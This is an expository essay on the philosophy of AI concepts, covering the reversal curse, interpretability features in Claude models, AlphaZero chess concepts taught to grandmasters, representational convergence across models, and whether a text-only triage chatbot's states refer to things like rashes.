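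The usual explanation is that most language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states that a sentence that goes from A to B directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the network, training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse facts at zero.

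Changing the training helps models answer reversed questions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order, and the models did far better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

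But a model that answers correctly in both directions may still have learned two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used four sets of reversal questions to compare two training methods in which the network fills in hidden words. Both methods worked only when training explicitly required the network to predict the item it would later have to name. When the researchers probed and measured the networks' internal representations, they found little evidence of a single version of each fact that served both directions. Their results suggested that the networks stored the forward and reverse facts as distinct entries.

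The reversal curse differs from Fred's trouble with Twain and Clemens, though both involve two modes of presentation of one person. The model can't get from "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" to "Daphne Barrington", the invented person it describes. Fred had never learned that Twain was Clemens, but the model was trained on a sentence stating that Barrington was the director, and it can complete that sentence. Having two modes of presentation doesn't explain why someone who has learned that they present the same person can use that fact in only one direction.

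The reversal curse is more of a problem for the claim that these models store thoughts with constituents. If a system stored the fact as a structure containing BARRINGTON and DIRECTOR OF 'A JOURNEY THROUGH TIME', we would expect it to find the structure from either part. The objection is not decisive, because people also remember some sequences better in one direction. Most people can name the letter after Q faster than the letter before it, and we don't conclude from this that they lack the concepts of the letters.

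Chalmers describes a similar failure in experiments that edit a model's stored facts. After researchers changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". Edits could also depend on the word used, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately.

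Chalmers's distinction between *occurrent* and *dispositional* attitudes helps explain why this need not conflict with the features that Anthropic found. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given moment, and a network would hold them in its activations. It would hold dispositional ones in its weights. The bridge feature belongs to the activations, while the reversal curse concerns facts stored in the weights. A model could use one representation for the bridge whatever words brought it up, and still have stored facts about the bridge that only certain words could retrieve. We therefore learn little from such a feature about how the model's knowledge of the bridge is organised.

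### From concepts to thoughts

Chalmers uses the bridge feature to distinguish two aims of research. *Conceptual interpretability* is finding out which concepts an AI system is using, and *propositional interpretability* is finding out its propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. He argues that conceptual interpretability is not enough. Finding both *kill* and *humans* active in a system doesn't reveal whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and anyone responsible for its safety needs to know which.

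Adding the concept *not* to the list in the second case wouldn't be enough, because the list wouldn't show what *not* applies to. It couldn't separate "kill robots, not humans" from "kill humans, not robots". Sue's beliefs raise the same problem without negation, because "Dave is taller than Cathy" and "Cathy is taller than Dave" have exactly the same parts. The number of possibilities grows quickly. If five people live in five countries, one in each, the same ten names are compatible with 120 arrangements.

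Even identifying the right proposition would not show whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is merely supposing it for the sake of argument. A system that predicts an earthquake is very different from one that aims to cause one. Chalmers therefore proposes a long-term goal he calls thought logging, which means building a tool that lists all of a system's important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

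Sparse autoencoders don't provide such a log, though Chalmers thinks they might eventually provide a log of concepts. That would first require separating the features that correspond to concepts from the rest. Templeton and colleagues found a feature related to sycophancy, for example, but a person can flatter others without thinking about flattery or even having the concept of it. The same could be true of a model in which this feature is active. Other features might correspond to whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or to attitudes, such as uncertainty.

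Chalmers's argument also implies that, on the psychological reading, an active bridge feature is at most a candidate for being a part of thoughts. To show that it is such a part, researchers would have to find states that combine it with other representations, as in the thought that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, and show that the model distinguishes different combinations of the same parts.

There is some evidence of combination in other cases. Chalmers describes work by Feng and others, who gave a model short texts about who lives where and trained one probe to find names and another to find countries. A third probe paired names with countries whose activations matched in a particular part of the space. Together the probes could recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers suggests combining such probes with sparse autoencoders, although he thinks much work remains.

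Lindsey and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, about inference. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that features for Texas became active on the way to this answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that prepare the model to name a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So an internal state that stands for Texas plays part of the role that a concept of Texas plays when a person makes this inference, although the model also used a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers didn't identify any internal state that means that Dallas is in Texas.

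Chalmers does not assume that propositional attitudes require a language of thought. A map can represent that a river runs north of a town without containing anything like a sentence, and he counts map-like states, and even the states of a thermostat, as propositional attitudes in a generalised sense. If he is right, a system could have something like beliefs and goals without having concepts in the psychological sense. Someone could then find out whether the system aims to kill humans without first finding its concept of a human.

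*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises an old objection to this programme. If we assign attitudes by choosing those that make best sense of a system's behaviour and organisation, several incompatible sets may fit equally well, and a thought log would then depend on the interpreter's choices. Margolis and Laurence made a similar objection to Dennett. The objection has less force against Chalmers, because he lets an interpreter use every fact about a network's weights, activations and training. But he concedes that there is no complete theory of how such facts determine what a state represents, so he can't yet show that they always pick out a single set of attitudes.

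### Are the features the model's own?

So far, this section has assumed that the features belong to Sonnet and not just to the autoencoder. One of several reasons to doubt this is that the number of features for a subject depends on the size of the autoencoder, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest autoencoder, two in the middle one, and eleven narrower ones in the largest. If features were Sonnet's concepts, Sonnet should have a definite number of concepts of San Francisco, regardless of which autoencoder was used to count them.

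An autoencoder can also lack features for things the model knows about. Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. They observed that usually only common subjects have their own features. They estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion features in use to have one for a subject that appears about once in a billion words. They stressed that the model may still have information about a subject that lacks its own feature. For example, it could pick out New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State.

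Suppose that in the earlier calculation (1, 0) stands for famous bridges and (0, 1) for San Francisco, and that the network produces (3, 4) by adding three units of the first to four of the second. The network then represents the bridge as a famous bridge in San Francisco. The autoencoder will still use the single direction (0.6, 0.8), because this makes the sum of strengths smaller. A researcher would then report one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, although the network had used two parts. A simple name and a description made of parts differ in mode of presentation, so the autoencoder's training objective would have determined which mode of presentation the researcher reported.

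Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey lists such absorption of one feature by another among several known failures, along with splitting, duplicate features and features that never become active. It also lists instability, where autoencoders started from different random numbers learn different features. Duplicates and inactive features are mostly a nuisance, but instability is more serious for anyone who wants to identify features with concepts, because the features differ even though the language model is the same.

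Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They call their notion of a feature "fuzzy", and say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They trace the replacement model, which copies Haiku imperfectly, so they treat its results as hypotheses about Haiku. They answer sceptics by pointing out that they tested these hypotheses on Haiku itself, and they regard the effects on its output as the most important check.

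Templeton and colleagues also have replies. They compared features in the smallest autoencoder with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the autoencoder was not just relabelling neurons. Another Claude model was also better at explaining 100 randomly chosen features, and predicting when they would be active, than it was for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Splitting may also be less worrying than it looks, since a large-scale map of San Francisco shows streets that a small-scale one leaves out, and both can be accurate.

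The map comparison works for asking what information the activations contain, but less well for asking which parts the network uses. Steering along a feature doesn't settle the second question either. Adding one unit of (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4) gives (3.6, 4.8), which increases both "famous bridge" and "San Francisco", so the output would change whether the later layers read the two parts separately or only the combined direction.

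A change at right angles to the feature would be more informative. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead changes the amounts along the two separate directions from 3 and 4 to 3.8 and 3.4, but the amount along the bridge direction is still 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5. If later layers use the bridge direction as a single unit, the network should behave as before. If they use "famous bridge" and "San Francisco" separately, its behaviour may change.

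## Chess concepts no person had: sameness of concepts across minds

Anthropic's researchers could name the bridge feature because they already had a concept of the bridge. A network may also represent things that nobody has a word for, especially if it outperforms people. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

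### Finding the concepts

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these to explore possible continuations, and the program plays the line that comes out best. Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.

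To find a direction, they compare the line that AlphaZero chose with a line that it considered and rejected. After every move, the chosen line must score at least as high along the direction as the rejected one. Suppose that activations have only two numbers:

| | After move 1 | After move 2 | After move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Rejected line | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 2) |

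The direction (1, 0) passes, because the chosen line scores 1, 2 and 4, while the rejected line scores 1, 1 and 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second move, where the chosen line scores 3 and the rejected line 4. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so many directions would pass. To narrow them down, Schut and colleagues look for a direction that uses few of the numbers, and they add more rejected lines that branch off at different moves. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the comparison. Unlike the test for stripes, this method doesn't need anyone to collect examples of a concept first.

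They discarded most of the directions they found as useless, in two steps. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained the early version to imitate the final one on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. A test of novelty then removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates.

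To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better result. But both sets of directions came from running the games through AlphaZero's network, so the test is evidence that an idea is rarer in human games. A grandmaster could understand an idea without often getting the chance to use it.

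The students' results also make it hard to separate learning one concept from getting better at chess. Students trained on examples of a concept improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as we would expect if they were learning the concept. But they also did better on random test positions, so the examples seem to have improved their chess in general.

### Teaching four grandmasters

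All four players were current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

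| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. This apparent waste of time weakened the position of Black's king, so that a few moves later White could safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without Black's pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero repositioned its queen to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the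 examples have in common.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because these results, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, give at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.32. However, this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four players, and the first player accounts for nearly half of the total gain.

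A bigger problem is that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas. A comparison group that studied equally surprising moves with no shared concept could have settled the question. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison for the computer student, but don't report one for the grandmasters. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It is reasonable evidence that the best human players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but weak evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

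### Concepts that nobody will ever acquire

Peacocke used unacquired concepts to argue that concepts can't be mental representations. In a 2005 passage that Margolis and Laurence quote, he says there may be concepts that human beings will never acquire, because of their intellectual limitations or because the expanding Sun will wipe them out first. The claim that there are concepts nobody will ever acquire makes sense and may well be true, but the claim that there are mental representations that are never in anyone's mind looks like a contradiction. Peacocke avoids this contradiction by distinguishing concepts by their possession conditions, the conditions a thinker must meet to have them. Such a condition can exist even if no thinker ever meets it.

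Suppose that one of the 13 chess concepts really was new. Before anyone built AlphaZero, Peacocke could have said that this concept existed and that nobody met its possession condition. Margolis and Laurence could have said that there was a type of mental representation with no tokens. They see no more reason to think every type must have tokens than to think every property must belong to something. A mental representation that nobody has is a contradiction only if "mental representation" means a token, which must be in somebody's mind.

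The two descriptions are so similar that the example doesn't favour either side. Peacocke even allows that one could sort mental representations by their possession conditions, though he denies that the resulting types are concepts. AlphaZero also shows that a concept can have tokens even if no person has acquired it, provided that AlphaZero's internal states count as mental representations. In that case, the new concept had a token in AlphaZero before any grandmaster learned it.

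Margolis and Laurence's reply leaves open what makes a type with no tokens the type it is. We can describe a word nobody has used by giving its spelling, because we already have an alphabet. The nearest thing to a spelling for the chess concept is a direction in the 19th or 23rd layer of AlphaZero's network. If that direction defined the type, no grandmaster could have a token of it, because no brain contains those layers. So the type has to depend on something a brain and a network could both have, such as a content or a conceptual role. We could describe a role in advance by saying which plans the representation would lead a player to consider, and in which positions, but this description would closely resemble one of Peacocke's possession conditions.

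The study can't provide an example of a concept that people will never acquire, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were easy to teach. We also can't conclude much from the five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve. With only four puzzles before the teaching and four after, slightly harder puzzles in the second set could have hidden any learning.

### What the grandmasters and AlphaZero came to share

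On the function reading, the grandmasters and AlphaZero would share a concept if it were true of the same positions for both. The study doesn't test this, because every puzzle was an example of a concept and the players never had to pick out positions where it doesn't apply. Such positions would help show whether a player had learned when to provoke a pawn move, for example, or would try it in every game. Agreement on a move is also weak evidence of a shared concept, since a player can find the right move for a different reason.

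It is even less clear that they share a sense. A grandmaster might be surprised to learn that the plan in one puzzle is the same as the plan in another, so Peacocke's test can distinguish the grandmaster's concepts. To apply the test to AlphaZero, we would first need to find complete thoughts in it, which nobody has done.

The players and AlphaZero might still share a type of representation if we sort representations by their roles. After the lessons, something in each player sometimes led from a position to the plan AlphaZero would choose. But other parts of the role probably differ. Schut and colleagues suggest that people bring expectations about which ideas suit which positions, whereas AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. One grandmaster said the queen move stopped a knight move and protected a pawn, but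 the study doesn't show that AlphaZero's network represents those reasons. As with Bob's and Anne's representations of Chomsky, we can ask how similar the roles are without expecting a yes-or-no answer about whether the representations are of the same type.

A name for the concept would make it easier to find out whether the grandmasters and AlphaZero share it. Schut and colleagues observe that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like old ones, so a new concept may need a new term. In 2025, Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, proposed with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos that people should coin words for machine concepts. If the grandmasters had a word for AlphaZero's plan, researchers could show them a mixture of positions, ask which ones the word applied to, and compare the answers with the positions' scores along AlphaZero's direction for the concept.

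Coining a word would not by itself give people and a machine a shared concept, because speakers can attach different concepts to one word, just as Bob attached two to "Noam Chomsky". But how people used the new word, including when they refused to apply it, would provide evidence that the chess study lacks.

### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Language models are easier to compare with people, because both can use the same words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, showed models one or more examples of descriptions paired with words, then gave them a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and asked for the word. LLaMA3-70B, the model they studied most closely, produced the intended word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

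Xu and colleagues then tried to mislead the model. They gave it a single example that paired the description in the question with a meaningless string, and it repeated the string. As they added correct examples for *other* concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. They concluded that the model was using relations between concepts rather than simply looking up descriptions in a list.

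They studied these relations by recording the activation for each description and calculating how similar it was to every other activation. They then compared the resulting tables of similarities by their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match. The correlation with the table from 120 examples was 0.80 for the table from one example and 0.97 for the table from 24 examples. With enough examples, the relations between concepts hardly depended on which examples the model had seen.

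They also compared the model's similarities with people's judgements:

- For pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, the correlation was 0.78. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, reached 0.46.
- When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 67.7%.
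- The model did worst on this task when people relied on colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text.

Xu and colleagues regard concepts as mental representations, but they classify concepts by what their descriptions refer to. They treat "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite" as two descriptions of the concept MOON. Someone could be surprised to learn that the glowing object is Earth's satellite, so these would be two concepts by Peacocke's test. A model that answers "moon" to both may have connected two modes of presentation, but the experiment was not designed to test whether it distinguishes them.

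An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable to language models. It used three methods from cognitive psychology to estimate how people and models organise concepts such as tools and reptiles. The structure estimated for people was consistent across cultures, languages and methods. The models' answers on each task resembled people's fairly closely, but the structure estimated for the same model varied much more from task to task.

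The models in that study are now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. But the later work doesn't refute its findings. Suresh and colleagues compared a model's answers on different tasks, while Xu and colleagues mostly analysed activations from one kind of task. A model could have a stable conceptual structure in its activations without using it consistently. Xu and colleagues warn that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text. This matters on the psychological reading, because a thinker who has a concept must be able to use it in many kinds of thought.

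### Do different models converge?

Xu and colleagues also compared many models and found that those that did well on the description task had more similar tables of similarities. They link this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the hypothesis is that models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get bigger and better, even when some learn from text and others from images. Huh and others suggested that this happens because the models are all approximating the same underlying reality.

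Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can appear more alike for two reasons that don't depend on how they represent reality. First, some measures of similarity give positive scores even for unrelated activations, and these scores rise with the number of dimensions in the activations. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each offer 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models is likely to be higher by chance alone.

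To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items, so that the activation for a picture of a dog might be compared with the one for a caption about a boat. They repeat this many times and count only the similarity that exceeds what shuffling usually produces. When a study reports the best match, they also take the best match after each shuffle. With this correction, the evidence for convergence largely disappeared for measures based on the whole space of activations. It survived for a measure that asks only whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbours. But the models did not agree about how near those neighbours were. Here is an invented example:

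| Distance from "dog" to | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "wolf" | 1 | 4 |
| "cat" | 2 | 5 |
| "car" | 9 | 6 |

Both models rank "wolf" nearest to "dog", then "cat", then "car", but "car" is almost as close as "cat" in the second model and much further away in the first. The neighbour measure is also less prone to chance agreement. If we compare the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,001 items, unrelated models should share about 1% of them (10 in 1,000), however long their activations are.

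Researchers still dispute whether models also converge in the wider sense. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for the best match can itself remove the trend, so the measures based on the whole space don't settle the question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on one such measure. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' common design, and that training makes them less alike.

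Even if two models agreed perfectly about every neighbour and every distance, their agreement would cover only the items researchers had given them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on another. Two models that agree about every animal in a collection of photographs might disagree about an animal that isn't in it.

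A larger collection would not show that the models share a sense. One system could arrange closed, straight-sided figures by their number of sides, and another by their number of corners. These numbers are always equal, so every distance in the first system would match the corresponding distance in the second. But "has three sides" and "has three corners" present triangles in different ways.

Similar geometry is better evidence of a shared concept if conceptual role determines meaning. Xu and colleagues appeal to this theory and argue that relations between a model's representations approximate the roles concepts play in human thought. But similarity is only one of these relations. The representations of "hot" and "cold" may lie close together because the words occur in similar sentences, even though calling a bath hot supports the opposite conclusions from calling it cold. To compare conceptual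 roles, researchers would also need to compare the inferences the representations support.

Geometry doesn't determine reference either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that when seeing a dog causes a brain state, the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina also cause it, so the causal link to the dog doesn't explain why the state represents the dog rather than the light or the image. The distances between states could therefore match in two systems even if one system's states represented dogs and the other's represented patterns of light.

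The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact copy of a person. The copy's brain states would have the same geometry as the original's. But on theories like Millikan's, a state gets its function from its history, so the copy's states would represent nothing because the copy has no history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees that the states would have no settled content at first, but he argues that they would acquire it as the copy interacted with the world and learned from its successes and failures. On both accounts, two systems can have the same internal geometry and still differ in what they represent.

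## A medical chatbot and the word "rash": what a system's concepts refer to

If matching geometry doesn't settle what a system's states represent, something else must, and for systems that work only with text, it isn't obvious what. In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin examined this problem using the example of a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and tells them how urgently they need care. The chatbot has only ever received text. If someone types "I have a rash", could the chatbot have the concept of a rash, or would it only have the word?

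Butlin separates three ways concepts can differ: in content, cognitive significance and conception. Content is what a concept refers to. Shingles and herpes zoster are the same disease, so SHINGLES and HERPES ZOSTER have the same content. They can still differ in cognitive significance, because a patient may know both names without realising that they name one disease. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance only if the thinker finds it obvious that they refer to the same thing, which is close to Peacocke's test. A conception is the information a thinker connects with a concept, such as beliefs and typical examples. A dermatologist's conception of shingles is much richer than a patient's, but the two people can still discuss the disease.

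The chatbot's conception of a rash might include everything in the textbooks about its causes and treatments, but no memory of seeing or feeling one. Butlin argues that the chatbot could still have a concept with the same content as ours, but that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could not.

### From what a system is for to what it represents

Like Millikan, Butlin starts from the claim that representation depends on function. The function of the statement "My skin is red" is to pass on the information that the speaker's skin is red. It can do this only if the skin is red, so it is true in that case and false otherwise. The parts of a system get their functions from the purpose of the whole. A state has the function of carrying certain information if that information helps the system achieve its purpose. So if we know a system's purpose, we can work out what it probably represents.

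OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text. This task requires information about which words it has received, in what order, and how words tend to follow one another. Butlin sees nothing in the task that requires information about skin, so he concludes that GPT-3 represents the word "skin" but not skin itself. A triage chatbot, by contrast, is meant to find out what is wrong with someone. It would probably do this by building up a record during the conversation, perhaps that the user has a red patch on one calf and lives in the tropics. Its advice is likely to be good if this record is accurate and bad if it isn't, so the record is about the user's skin and not just the user's words.

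One objection is that GPT-3 seemed to know a lot about the world, since it answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly without any helpful context in the prompt. Butlin replies that when GPT-3 names the king who came before John, it might represent that John succeeded Richard I, or only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers the second explanation, partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too.

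Another objection is that people used GPT-3 for much more than predicting words. Butlin answers that only the purposes that shaped an artefact determine what its states represent. For example, holding a door open is a possible use of a dictionary, but not the purpose it was written for. If someone sets up a triage service by writing instructions for an existing language model, the instructions give the model a new use without changing its weights, so by Butlin's rule its states represent what they did before. One could reply that the model and its instructions together are a new artefact designed for triage.

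### The arthritis patient

The argument so far implies only that the chatbot can represent things outside language. Butlin also requires that it can recombine its representations systematically and that it has *our* concept of a rash, not a category of its own that happens to overlap with rashes. For the second requirement, he relies on social externalism, the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on what other people mean by the word. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed this view in the 1970s.

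Burge's best-known example, from 1979, is a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction. It seems natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis. If so, he had the concept of arthritis even though he didn't fully understand what the word applied to.

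Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and the same experiences, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There, "I have arthritis in my thigh" would be true. On the function reading, the word stands for a different concept in each community:

| | An inflamed finger joint | The ailment in his thigh |
|---|---|---|
| "Arthritis" in the actual community | true | false |
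| "Arthritis" in the imagined community | true | true |

Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so nothing inside him alone can determine which function his word stands for.

Philosophers disagree about how a community fixes what a concept refers to. Butlin considers three accounts and argues that all of them would cover a chatbot. According to Putnam and Burge, non-experts defer to experts, as the man deferred to his doctor. A chatbot might likewise call a felt-tip mark a "tattoo" and stop when a user corrected it. Laura and François Schroeter hold that people's concepts belong to a common tradition if they treat a word as automatically referring to the same thing each time. Someone who first meets the phrase "prairie style" in a book about architecture forms a concept that inherits its reference from the phrase. Fodor and Millikan hold that a concept refers to what it tracks,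 and that other people can help with the tracking. If Anne knows that curlews are nearby only because Bob mentions hearing them, her concept still tracks curlews. A state in a chatbot that becomes active when users report headaches could track headaches in the same way.

The comparison with deference depends on whether the chatbot retains corrections. Burge's patient will presumably remember what the doctor told him. A chatbot that accepts a correction without storing it may make the same mistake in its next conversation, so its deference seems rather superficial.

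### Knowing about red without seeing it

Some philosophers believe that certain concepts require experience. If nobody can have the concept RED without having seen red, a text-only chatbot can't have it, and may be unable to have RASH either. Butlin questions this view with the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but earned a degree and wrote books, and it is far from clear that she didn't understand "red". Reading "kick" activates parts of the brain associated with the legs, but Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, can surely understand "Smith kicked the winning penalty".

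These examples only partly support Butlin. They show that a person can do without one sense or one part of the body, but Keller could still touch things and Clark can see people kick, whereas a text-only chatbot has no senses. Butlin accepts that the chatbot's conception would differ more from ours, but maintains that such differences don't generally prevent understanding.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an experiment on what a system can learn about colour from text. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the names of some reds, with the three numbers that specify each colour on a screen, and GPT-3 could then predict the numbers for blues. To check that it wasn't just recalling colour codes, they also rotated the colour space, so that the usual numbers no longer applied. GPT-3 had apparently learned how colours are related to one another, which is part of most people's conception of red. As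 with the matching geometries in the previous section, this doesn't establish that its states referred to colours.

### Where the line falls today

Butlin compared a text predictor with a chatbot that nobody had yet built. Today's chatbots don't clearly belong to either category. Their developers first train a network to predict text, then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a fallacy to infer that such systems only predict tokens from the fact that they were first trained to predict text.

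They agree with Butlin that predicting the next token doesn't seem suited to giving internal states a function that concerns the world. But they report Mollo and Millière's argument that later training can do this. If people prefer accurate answers, training favours internal states that help to produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how things are in the world. If this is right, Butlin's line separates two stages in the training of one network rather than two kinds of product.

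The argument is weaker for a triage chatbot than for a trivia quiz. Someone who ranks answers about an imaginary patient can't examine the patient's skin, and may prefer an answer because it sounds right. Training would then favour states that help the chatbot sound right. A developer who rewarded only diagnoses that later examinations confirmed would have a much better case for saying the chatbot's states are about skin.

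*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls the objection from missing senses fragile because it applies only to models that lack them, and many systems now process images as well as text. But on Mollo and Millière's account, neither images nor a body would be necessary or sufficient for reference. This also fits Butlin's argument, since a network whose only task was to fill in missing parts of photographs would need information about how rashes look, but not about which ones are dangerous.

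Tools may make more difference. Some language models now work as coding agents, which write programs, run tests and try again when the tests fail. Whether a program works doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the agent's text convincing. If developers train an agent on such results, then by Butlin's own standard the training should favor representing the program and not just words about it. The same would be broadly true of a triage system that could order blood tests and whose training depended on the results.

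*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also challenges Butlin's view of pure text predictors, because representing the world may be a good means of predicting words. Its main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered these activations, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

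So a system trained only to continue sequences can represent more than the symbols in them. It is less clear whether it can represent the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concedes that the rules of Othello are a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. The list of moves also fully determines the position on the board, whereas a patient's messages don't determine whether the patient has a rash. Still, Butlin's step from "its task concerns only words" to "it represents only words" seems too quick. The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to photographs and to text in six languages, so it is hard to describe as representing a word.

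### Meaning from conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject Butlin's whole approach. They argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, so a system's meanings depend on how its internal states relate to one another. On this view, nobody can tell what meanings a system has from its training data, its design or the task it was trained on.

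Their main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. Nobody who learned the word had considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference can't determine the concept. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that has learned how stamps, letters and delivery are connected therefore has part of the meaning. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that connects rashes with skin, itching and allergies has part of the meaning of "rash".

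The example shows less than Piantadosi and Hill claim. It gives good reason to think that people don't learn the word by going through the things it applies to. But a function can be true of glass stamps whether or not anyone has thought of them, so the example doesn't count against the function reading. Despite their title, Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

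Piantadosi and Hill were responding to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus listens in on messages between two people on land and learns to imitate them, but it couldn't pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that it never learned what "coconut" means. Piantadosi and Hill answer that people used the word "water" meaningfully long before they knew that water was H₂O, and couldn't have picked it out by its chemical composition. On their view, learning the composition enriched a meaning the word already had. This is a fair reply to the claim that the octopus understands nothing, but people who knew no chemistry could still find water by looking for it.

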